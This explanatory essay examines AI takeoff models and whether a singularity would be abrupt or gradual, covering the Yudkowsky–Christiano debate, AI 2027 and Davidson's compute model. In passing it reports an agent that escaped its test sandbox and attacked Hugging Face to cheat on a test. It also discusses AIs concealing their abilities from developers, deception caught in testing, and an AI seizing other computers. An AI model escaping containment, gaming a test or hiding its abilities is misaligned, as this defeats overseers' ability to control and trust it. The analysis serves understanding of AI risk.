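# Does the singularity come as a step or as an extended interval? Models of AI takeoff and how layers of software shape the change people feel

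## What would it mean for the singularity to be a step or an interval?

The technological singularity is a break in human history that some writers expect smarter-than-human machines to cause. Transformative AI is a broader term for AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A fast takeoff takes days to months, and a slow one takes years. The change is a step if it is over before people can respond, and an interval if it lasts long enough for them to respond while it is still happening. Because most people encounter AI through apps, employers and public services, the change they feel may be quite different from the change inside the laboratories.

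Some of the people who build AI think the singularity has already begun. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported that Altman said "we're now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast released on 25 July 2026. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and is now Altman's rival, wrote much the same on X that month and had been making the argument since January, as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted. Their July comments came just after an embarrassing incident at OpenAI. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that an AI system under test had got out of its sealed environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, to try to cheat on the test.

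The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, replied that none of the executives had defined the word. He tried several definitions and found that none fitted. People can still switch the systems off, humans have not merged with computers, and no machine beats every expert at everything. He based that last judgment partly on a list of ten hard tasks, of which he credited AI with two at most. Such a count can go out of date within months, but his complaint about definitions holds up well. ABC News explained Altman's remark as the point where AI can improve itself, Quiroz-Gutierrez as AI surpassing humans, and The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* as the point where humankind can no longer keep up with AI's self-improvement. These are three different events that could happen in different years.

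The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that anyone would be able to tell when the singularity had begun. In an interview that The Week summarises, he compared it to falling into a black hole. A person falling in crosses the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing returns, and everything still seems the same to them. In November, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) appeared in a package of articles titled "Welcome to the Singularity", but the page still ended with the question of whether the singularity had begun.

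### Where the word comes from

The earliest use of the term usually cited is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Ulam's account of the conversation does not mention intelligent machines.

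In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His argument gives a reason to expect each machine to exceed the last, but it doesn't establish whether each round of design would take an afternoon or a decade.

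The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge combined the two ideas in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). Vinge would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge's singularity is the point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and the change might come "in the blink of an eye". Readers mostly remember the singularity as a step, but the essay also describes a long approach, in which automation takes over higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas become commonplace in months rather than decades. Vinge expected people to see the singularity looming for years and still be surprised when it came.

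As definitions of the singularity multiplied, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that many of them lacked separate premises and conclusions. His example was an old definition that placed the singularity at the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down, which is the steepest point of an S-shaped curve.

The computer scientist Amnon Eden tried to impose some order. Eden (2010) asked a philosophy conference in Munich whether a singularity was a discontinuity, like a phase transition in physics (water freezing, say), or a process, like the "waves" of social change that the futurist Alvin Toffler described. The book that grew out of this effort left the matter open: Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, wrote of "an event or phase". They did, however, give the idea a form that other writers could use. As Thorstad (2024),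 in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, restates it, a singularity hypothesis has three parts:

- It names a quantity.
- It claims that the growth of this quantity will accelerate.
- It claims that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

Accounts of the singularity use different quantities. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) lists intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic growth, and the density of energy flow through a system, which the physicist Eric Chaisson traces from galaxies to aeroplanes. A person can accept part of the hypothesis without the rest. Chaisson accepts the acceleration and expects superintelligence, but he denies the discontinuity because he thinks this leap matters no more on a cosmic scale than earlier ones did.

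"Acceleration" can also mean different things. Thorstad points out that a quantity that doubles every two years, a very fast pace for most things, still needs twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Its absolute gains get larger each year, but its percentage growth stays the same. Many writers on the intelligence explosion have in mind hyperbolic growth, which is faster because each doubling takes less time than the last. In the simplest case, each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Real quantities tend to stop following such curves. Thorstad's example is world population, which a famous 1960 model projected would follow a hyperbola to infinity in 2026.

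"Discontinuity" here means a turning point in history, which is broader than its mathematical meaning. Eden allows this turning point to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades.

### A cliff and a very steep slope

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit (2022), in *Continuity Assumptions*, starts from the mathematician's meaning. The Heaviside step function equals 0 before some moment and 1 from that moment on. It never takes the value one half. Compare it with a smooth S-curve such as

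$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-kt}}$$

where a larger $k$ makes the climb steeper. The climb from 10% to 90% takes about $4.4/k$. If time is in years and $k$ is 2.2, it takes two years; if $k$ is 1,600, it takes about a day. From far enough away both look like the step function, but for any finite $k$ the curve passes through every value in between.

The values in between matter to Kulveit because they represent actual systems, such as AIs that are fairly general, or that try to deceive people but are still bad at it. Suppose developers repeatedly test a model for deception during training. If the change is continuous, they should find clumsy deception before competent deception, and can stop, study it and try a remedy. If the change is a true step, every earlier test looks fine and the next system is already beyond control. Kulveit suspects that people's intuitions about which of these worlds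 they live in underlie much of the disagreement over AI safety, and that single observations rarely change those intuitions. Kulveit doesn't think continuity makes anyone safe, because it gives people more than one try but they may waste those tries.

A commenter on the essay asked how an AI that improves continuously from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours would differ in practice from a jump. Kulveit answered that an AI able to learn so quickly would probably have had impressive predecessors, and that a developer with fast enough automatic oversight could still halt the training partway. The commenter was unpersuaded and thought that even two years would probably be wasted, though thirty would be different. Other commenters suggested that whether the change is mathematically continuous matters less than whether it is too fast to respond to.

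This seems right, and it is why the definitions above use response time to separate a step from an interval. Although no one in the exchange says so, it follows that the same curve can be an interval for one responder and a step for another. A program that checks a training run every minute can act several hundred times during a ten-hour climb, while a legislature that needs three years to pass a law cannot act even once during a two-year climb.

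Whether progress looks continuous also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Kulveit distinguishes continuity in calendar time from continuity in learning time, meaning the effort that goes into training. Progress at the board game Go seemed to jump when the programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero appeared, but the jump is much smaller when skill is plotted against training effort. If training effort suddenly increases a lot, skill will seem to jump in calendar time even if it rises smoothly with effort.

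### Speed, continuity and visibility

People arguing about the singularity often conflate how fast the change is, whether it is continuous, and whether people can see it while it happens. Each can vary without the others. The 24-hour scenario is continuous and extremely fast. Bostrom's black hole has a definite point of no return that nobody notices. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book made the term popular, predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Sixteen years is hardly a step, yet Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break.

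In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" along "one smooth curve", and that living through it would probably feel impressive but manageable. He suggested this is because people marvel briefly at each new ability and then take it for granted. The essay describes the curve as vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, makes the same observation in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, and uses it to argue against the claim that the singularity is here. An exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it, so feeling that you are at a critical moment is not evidence that you are. Seth's point holds for a true exponential, which grows by the same factor over any ten years. On a hyperbola the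 doubling times shrink, so someone who measured several doublings could in principle tell the difference, but the feeling would still not be evidence.

How long a transition seems also depends on the scale of the chart. On a chart of the last thousand years that is twenty centimetres wide, two years take up 0.4 millimetres, about the width of a pencil line, so any transition that fits inside them will look vertical. But somebody living through those two years has time to lose a job, retrain for another and lose that one too, and a government has time to hold an inquiry and publish its findings.

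A transition of about that length can still finish abruptly. Thorstad describes a model of Bostrom's in which machine intelligence takes 7.5 months to double, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Nothing physical reaches infinity, so the model must fail somewhere before the end. In the model, the growth from a thousandfold to infinity takes about three days. The whole transition is an interval, but anyone who waits for dramatic evidence before acting will experience it as a step.

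### Four curves

The question also needs a subject, since several things could change suddenly or gradually:

- The capability of the best AI system, meaning what it can do when somebody tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Good's argument is about this curve.
- The speed of AI research. If AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, progress per month may rise. Axios had this curve in mind when it described the singularity as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution, and it added that people still chose the research goals and checked the results in August 2026.
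- Economic output, on which the researcher Paul Christiano based a well-known definition of slow takeoff.
- Felt change, or what users, workers and citizens notice in their tools, jobs and surroundings.

The four influence one another, but they need not have the same shape. A jump in research speed would probably raise capability soon afterwards. Output and felt change face more obstacles. Axios wrote that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life, because companies must redesign how they work and workers must decide when to trust the new systems.

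Part of the summer 2026 dispute between Marcus and Altman goes away once capability, output and felt change are treated as separate curves. Marcus pointed out that companies that had cut staff in the name of AI were quietly hiring again, and that the promised age of abundance had not arrived. This was evidence about output and felt change. Altman was talking mainly about what AI systems could now do, and had conceded a year earlier that the world looked much less strange than one might expect. They can both be right about output and felt change, but they also disagree about capability itself, and no choice of definitions will settle that.

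### Models, agents and layers

An AI model, of the kind behind a chatbot, is a very large mathematical function. Training sets its billions of internal numbers so that, given some text, it produces a plausible and useful continuation. It does nothing until a program sends it an input. An AI agent is a model combined with a program that gives it a goal, carries out the actions its output calls for (such as opening a web page or running code), feeds the results back in and repeats. The system that broke into Hugging Face was an agent running on two OpenAI models. An agent can become more capable because its model improves or because somebody gives the same model better tools.

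An abstraction layer is a part of a system that hides how the parts beneath it work and provides a stable way to use them. For example, a driver who switches from a petrol car to an electric one still presses the right pedal to go faster, although almost everything the pedal controls is different. Similarly, when a company replaces the language model behind a chat window, the user still types the same kind of question into the same box. Most people reach AI through several such layers, which is why the curve of AI capability and the curve of change people feel may differ so much in shape.

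## Why do some forecasters expect a sudden leap?

The case for a sudden leap starts from Good's idea of a machine that designs a better machine, and it depends on three premises. One is that designing AI is intellectual work. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides this work into choosing experiments and carrying them out. A researcher thinks of a change that might help a model learn, writes the code, trains a small model to test it, and interprets the result. All of this happens on computers, so an AI could in principle do it.

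Another premise is that an AI good enough at this work can improve its successor. In an online exchange with Christiano in September 2021, Yudkowsky pointed out that humans have no experience of anything similar, because we can't access our own source code or make a copy of ourselves to test changes on.

The argument depends mostly on the remaining premise, that each round of improvement goes faster than the last. The blogger Scott Alexander tested this premise with a thought experiment in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In it, Elon Musk replaces his brain with an equally capable computer that he can edit, and needs a year to find a change that raises his IQ by one point. The next point might take longer, because he has already made the easiest discovery, or it might take less time, because he is now slightly smarter. An intelligence explosion requires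 the second effect to be stronger, and growth models represent the balance between the two with a single number, the returns to research.

Yudkowsky expects a sudden leap because past rates of progress depended on human brains. Kurzweil had predicted that the density of transistors on chips would keep doubling every eighteen months even after superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine minds that run a million times faster than ours. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so they probably wouldn't need eighteen months to design the next generation of chips, though Alexander notes that at such speeds something other than thinking would become the limit.

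These premises give a reason to expect acceleration, but forecasters who expect a sudden step need further reasons. Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, also expects AI to speed up AI research until growth runs away. In his version, AI first doubles the speed of the whole field, doubles it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that.

### What could make the change abrupt

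Yudkowsky's favourite reason is that a mind may lack one ability that makes all its others useful. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery of humans but less than 10% of the effect on the world. He suggests that chimps already have perception, a stock of concepts, and memory for events and skills. Adding some capacity for reflection could produce an animal that can build a nuclear plant, even though evolution had selected it only for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting its neighbours. An AI might likewise be a useful but limited tool for years until somebody added the missing ability.

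He also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The outcome depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each one in this generation. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons, then after 10,000 generations about 45 are left with a factor of 0.999, and there are about 22 billion with a factor of 1.001. A tiny change in design can therefore produce a very different outcome without any discontinuity in the physics.

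Alexander found this comparison confusing, because an AI's discoveries don't decay the way neutrons do. Any AI that can consistently improve itself is already above the threshold in some sense, and the open question is how fast it improves. The chain reaction shows that a gradual change can have an abrupt effect, but it doesn't establish that AI research has such a threshold.

Some forecasters also expect a sudden leap because AIs can be copied. A human researcher takes decades to raise and train, but a company can start another copy of an AI as soon as it has a free chip. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a leading company in 2027 could run 200,000 copies of an automated researcher on 5% of its computing power. Yudkowsky adds that developers could make the AI itself larger by giving it a hundred times as many chips. Nobody would have to build a factory first, so the workforce could grow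 enormously in the week after the first success.

Secrecy could make even steady progress look sudden. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten remarked that gradual work inside a laboratory looked instantaneous to the public on the day AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky expects research prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale, and he thinks a capable enough AI might hide its abilities from its own developers. An AI that could conceal only 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to wait until it could conceal everything, and then to act. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, agrees at least that AI companies are best placed to track how much of their research AI is doing, and that outsiders would have to infer it from much less reliable signs.

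### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

The economist Robin Hanson thought this whole picture underrated how many people it takes to improve anything. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog in late 2008, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.)

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to build tools useful for improving one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

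Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he put together a team to do that. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson didn't think Engelbart was held back by a missing insight, and doubted that even traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped him much. Useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

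Hanson also argued that one firm is less likely to leave the rest behind when information leaks, because its competitors copy whatever works. He thought leaks explained why farming and industry enriched many groups, whereas the first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every rival. Because information leaks more easily now than in the past, he expected many groups to benefit from the next great change too.

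Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson's factors mattered but added one that he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. A better text editor may save an engineer an hour a day but doesn't improve the brain that does the inventing, whereas AI research produces a better inventor. Yudkowsky also noted that computers, unlike ideas, can have only one user at a time, so an AI that seized the world's poorly defended machines could keep other AIs from using them. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would build up a bigger advantage than teams of people with tools.

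Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of scanned human brains, which now looks unlikely. His argument about leaks doesn't depend on that prediction, but AlphaGo shows its limits. Another of Alexander's readers observed that AlphaGo's main components had been in public papers for years. Even though everyone had access to this information, a single company combined the components first.

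### Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021

Christiano took over the gradualist side with a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, which restated that side's position as a prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky, by contrast, mainly expected output to keep growing by about 5% a year until a superintelligence killed everyone within seconds.

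Yudkowsky and Christiano differed partly over how quickly the world adopts inventions. Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep early AI from doing much for the economy. He thought a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when the world ended. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build things, and pointed to factories, robots, solar panels and data centres as areas where AI could raise output.

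The deeper disagreement was about earlier, weaker systems. Christiano argued that before any AI is great at improving itself, another will be mediocre at it. If one system could set off an intelligence explosion in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and the explosion would already have happened. Yudkowsky accepted that the mediocre system would come first, but thought it might come only a month earlier, or an hour. He also denied that having most of the ideas brings most of the results. His example was that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.

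Christiano's answer to the chimpanzee example was that evolution hadn't been selecting for engineering ability, and a trait can change abruptly once selection for it begins. AI companies are already trying very hard to make AI useful, so they should find the easy improvements early, leaving no room for a large jump. In a follow-up conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he similarly attributed AlphaGo's rapid progress to how little anyone had previously invested in Go. Yudkowsky replied that even well-funded fields leave some approaches unexplored. Before the Wright brothers, plenty of money went into transport, but hardly any went into what they were building.

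In the longest-lasting argument, Yudkowsky held that some measure of progress will always look smooth in hindsight, even if the world ends abruptly. For example, the first self-sustaining nuclear pile was almost self-sustaining an hour earlier. When Alexander wrote up the debate, the forecaster Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly stayed on the existing trend for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The writer Gwern answered that you can't tell from a perplexity score what a model can do. A slight improvement in the score might be the difference between a toy and a useful product.

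Yudkowsky called this a shell game: when a surprising ability appears, gradualists point to a different trend line that stayed straight. Christiano thought the accusation was bogus. He was willing to forecast jobs, revenue or any benchmark in advance, and said that if none of those counted, Yudkowsky should name something that did. He also objected that Yudkowsky kept saying events had caught gradualists off guard without first making forecasts of his own.

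A smooth trend is good evidence if someone names it beforehand and extends it correctly, but hardly any evidence if someone picks it out afterwards. Even a correct forecast of perplexity is little help if nobody knows which score comes with a dangerous ability. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's more recent book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still makes this argument. The argument is a strong reason to doubt precise dates but a much weaker reason to expect a jump, because an ability can arrive gradually even if nobody can predict when.

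Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to bet on, since both expected the near future to look fairly ordinary. They eventually bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad within a few years, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely than Christiano did. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This slightly favours Yudkowsky's view, but progress can be faster than expected and still be smooth. Alexander reports that Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

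### The AI 2027 scenario

Yudkowsky had complained that gradualists never described their future concretely. In April 2025 a group of forecasters who expected a fast takeoff described theirs month by month. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on building AIs that can do AI research. Their central quantity is the progress multiplier. If OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one week with AI as they would in three weeks without it, the multiplier is 3. In the story it is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 by January 2027, and then the company reaches four stages in quick succession:

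| Stage | What the AI can do | Assumed multiplier | Human-only research needed to reach the next stage | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding of the best engineer, much faster and more cheaply | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best researcher, much faster and more cheaply | 25 | 19 years | August 2027 |
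| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far better than any human's | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task far better than any human | 2,000 | – | December 2027 |

The step from the second stage to the third, for example, would take human researchers 19 years. At 25 times their speed it would take nine months, and at 250 times, four weeks. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during the step, so Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives a median of about three and a half months. However, faster research doesn't increase the number of improvements available to find. If human researchers would run out of improvements after ten years, AIs working a hundred times faster would run out after 36 days.

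OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, so the story allows for the leaks Hanson had in mind. But at a multiplier of 250, a three-month lead equals about sixty years of human research, so copying protects competitors much less.

The multipliers are educated guesses. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about a hundred times faster, but that waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next would limit the overall speedup to about five times. For the superhuman researcher, they started from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that with a tenth of the computing power they would work at 60% of their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for the leading companies and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. Researchers who think 30 times faster have a thirtieth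 of the computing power for each hour they work, so the gain is 30 × 0.22, or about 7. They tripled that because there would also be 30 times as many researchers, and multiplied it by 2.5 because every researcher would be as good as the best. They then roughly halved the result, because copies share blind spots, to get 26.

A second method gave 24, and a third gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside because it felt too high. The jump to 250 relies on a survey of eight friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland are open about all this, and they give very wide ranges, such as 2.4 to a million years for the human research needed for the last step. But the simulation treats the multipliers as known, so the true uncertainty is even wider.

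Critics mostly argue that such large multipliers ignore bottlenecks. If AI can't speed up a tenth of the work, the whole can't go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AIs could also choose better experiments and so need fewer. Alexander, who rewrote the scenario for publication, argues similarly in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips, and that better algorithms account for about half of recent progress. The reply is logical, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on how much better than the best human an AI could be at choosing experiments. No one has measured that, and the main evidence is the survey of eight friends.

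The blogger titotal's well-known critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, addresses the code that forecasts when the first stage will arrive, not the takeoff forecast. Lifland accepted some of its points. He also told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the takeoff forecast had influenced the spacing of the stages but otherwise mainly explained the team's reasoning, partly because changing the story's dates would have been so much work. When AI 2027 was published, Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. By the end of 2025, the team's new model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before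 that point.

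## Why do others expect a transition lasting years?

Forecasters who doubt a sudden leap fall into two camps. Christiano and others expect AI to transform the world economy within a few years, along a very steep but continuous curve. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did.

### How slow is a slow takeoff?

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if a four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. If output doubles over four years at a steady annual rate $g$, then

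$$(1+g)^4 = 2, \qquad g = 2^{1/4} - 1 \approx 0.19$$

so the economy grows by about 19% a year. To double in one year it must grow by 100%. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double, so even the "slow" version is about six times faster than normal.

Growth can vary from year to year and still meet the definition. An economy that grows by 5%, 12%, 25% and 40% in four successive years has doubled, and if it doubles again in the fifth year, the takeoff still counts as slow. If it instead grows by 5% in each of the first four years and 100% in the fifth, the takeoff is fast. The slow takeoff includes a few years of visible upheaval before the economy doubles in a single year. Christiano expects those years because AI good enough to produce 50% growth should arrive years before AI good enough to produce 100%.

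History gives this expectation some support. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked whether world output had ever doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. The clearest exception came between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years although it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. A second, less certain exception came in the preceding six thousand years, around the start of farming. The industrial revolution was slow by this test. But farming and industry are the two changes most like the one these forecasters expect, and one of them may be an exception, so the support is limited. The ancient figures are also rough reconstructions.

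Smooth progress in AI could also fail the test. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part starts tiny and grows very quickly, total output barely changes until that part is nearly as big as the rest.

A commenter on the post, apparently Christiano, worked out where the boundary lies. Suppose that AI output simply adds to human output, which is fixed at 1, and that AI output $a$ grows by a factor $k$ each year. The economy first doubles within a year when

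$$1 + ka = 2(1 + a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{1}{k-2}$$

If AI output triples each year, $a$ is 1, so AI already produces as much as all humans do. Over the previous four years, AI output has grown from about 1% of human output to 100%. With a little ordinary growth added, the economy has doubled in that time, which just meets the definition of slow. The discussion doesn't cover faster cases, but if AI output grows tenfold each year, $a$ is one eighth. The economy would then have grown about 12% beyond its usual trend before the year in which it doubled.

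The commenter thought AI's economic output was already growing faster than threefold a year, and had raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff by this definition from 30% to between 40% and 50%, though mostly for cases close to the boundary. The commenter also expected people and AI to produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, which would bring the growth forward. Another participant thought this effect would be negligible. Watching revenue might help them settle whether the takeoff will be fast or slow. If AI earns tens of trillions of dollars a year before it becomes transformative, the takeoff will very likely be slow, but if it earns only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer will depend on how people value AI companies' future profits.

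### Davidson's model

Christiano's definition describes the result of a takeoff but not what would set its speed. Davidson (2023) modelled what would set it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. The model estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its value in the 2020 economy. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the change and could reorganise for it within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they do.

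Alexander's summary, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, describes the starting point as AI that can do 20% of jobs. This is different from 20% of tasks, because AI could do a fifth of the tasks in every job without replacing any workers.

The model's main quantity is effective compute. Training an AI takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and better algorithms achieve more with each one. For the largest training run in the world, Davidson therefore multiplies three things:

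$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software efficiency} \times \text{operations per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

If algorithms in 2025 need a tenth as many operations as those in 2020 to reach the same result, each operation in 2025 does the work of ten in 2020.

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. He bases this partly on a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger, and after comparing what the two could do, he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough. That would make the gap 300 × 300, or 90,000 times. Comparing brain sizes gives a much smaller gap. People with brains 10% bigger seem to score about five IQ points higher, and if that trend continued a very long way, 10 to 100 times as much compute might be enough.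 Davidson considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

Davidson estimates that people could cross a 10,000-fold gap in about eight years without help from AI, by spending more, making better chips and improving algorithms. With some further bottlenecks, the estimate rises to about twelve years.

Then AI begins to help. Suppose it automates half the tasks in AI research. The human researchers can all move to the other half, so output at least doubles. A company can also run far more AIs than it ever had researchers, but the work that only humans can do still holds up the rest. With Davidson's best guess about how severe this bottleneck is, output can rise at most eightfold. More generally, when AI automates a share $x$ of the tasks, output rises by a factor between

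$$\frac{1}{1-x} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{(1-x)^3}$$

At 20% automation the factor is between 1.25 and 2, and at 75% it is between 4 and 64. Faster research raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks and speed up research further. In Davidson's best-guess case, this feedback shortens the takeoff from twelve years to about five.

He then ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs, rejecting combinations that implied AI could already do much more than it did in 2023. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code and published a version that anyone can adjust, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The table gives the number of years from 20% to 100%. A tenth of the results are shorter than the first figure, and a tenth are longer than the last.

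| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulation in which full automation needs far less compute | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own judgement | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

The compute needed for full automation matters most. In the second row, Davidson lowered its median by a factor of about 100,000. When the goal is that close, the gap can't be very large, and developers can cross much of it by putting a bigger share of the world's existing chips into a single training run. The size of the gap matters next most. If the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a wider gap makes the takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner, because weaker AI arrives and starts helping earlier. The next two inputs are how much duplicated work reduces the benefit of doubling a company's research staff, and how much additional research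 improves the software.

The model assumes that ability rises continuously with effective compute, so its results are not evidence for that assumption. Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a jump around the human level worth more than ten years of progress, and he widened his own range partly for that reason. The model also leaves out training data and the delay between developing a system and using it.

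The three years may also end in something close to a step. Davidson expected that within a year of AI being able to do every cognitive task, AI would be far better than people at nearly all of them, because so many AIs could work on improving algorithms. Alexander compares the whole takeoff to Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the points next to it but the slope is still dangerously steep to ski down.

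Some of Davidson's growth estimates now look too low. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, investment 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms at least threefold. Together, these increase effective compute roughly tenfold a year. Davidson assumed that human effort alone would increase it about fivefold a year at first, slowing later to 2.5-fold. Neither work makes this comparison, but at tenfold a year, closing a 10,000-fold gap takes four years rather than eight, before any speedup from AI research. Genewein and colleagues also cite later work by Davidson and Eth that implies even faster growth.

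The newer figures favour the shorter half of Davidson's range, but they don't mean the whole estimate should be halved. Davidson knew that algorithms were improving faster on particular benchmarks, and deliberately assumed slower progress towards an AI that can do everything. Investment also can't grow 2.5-fold a year for very long before the size of the world economy limits it.

### Hanson's growth modes

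Hanson expects a transition lasting years because of economic history, not because of anything about AI. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found that output grew at a fairly steady rate for a very long time, switched to a much faster rate, and then held fairly steady at the new rate, rather than accelerating continuously. He called each steady period a growth mode. The figures below come from his later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*.

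| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

Each switch was quick compared with the old doubling time. The change to farming took a few thousand years, or roughly 1% of the hunting economy's doubling time. The change to industry took a few centuries, perhaps a third of the farming economy's doubling time. The same proportions applied to a 15-year doubling time would give a transition of between two months and five years. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson settles on the long end of that range and predicts that within about a century, the economy will change over five years or less to a mode in which it doubles every month or faster.

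Hanson estimates that if the change were as gradual as the industrial revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. Two years after that, output might have grown a millionfold. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, and Hanson's economy might not meet that test. So although Hanson argued for gradual change against Yudkowsky in 2008, he may have been describing a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense.

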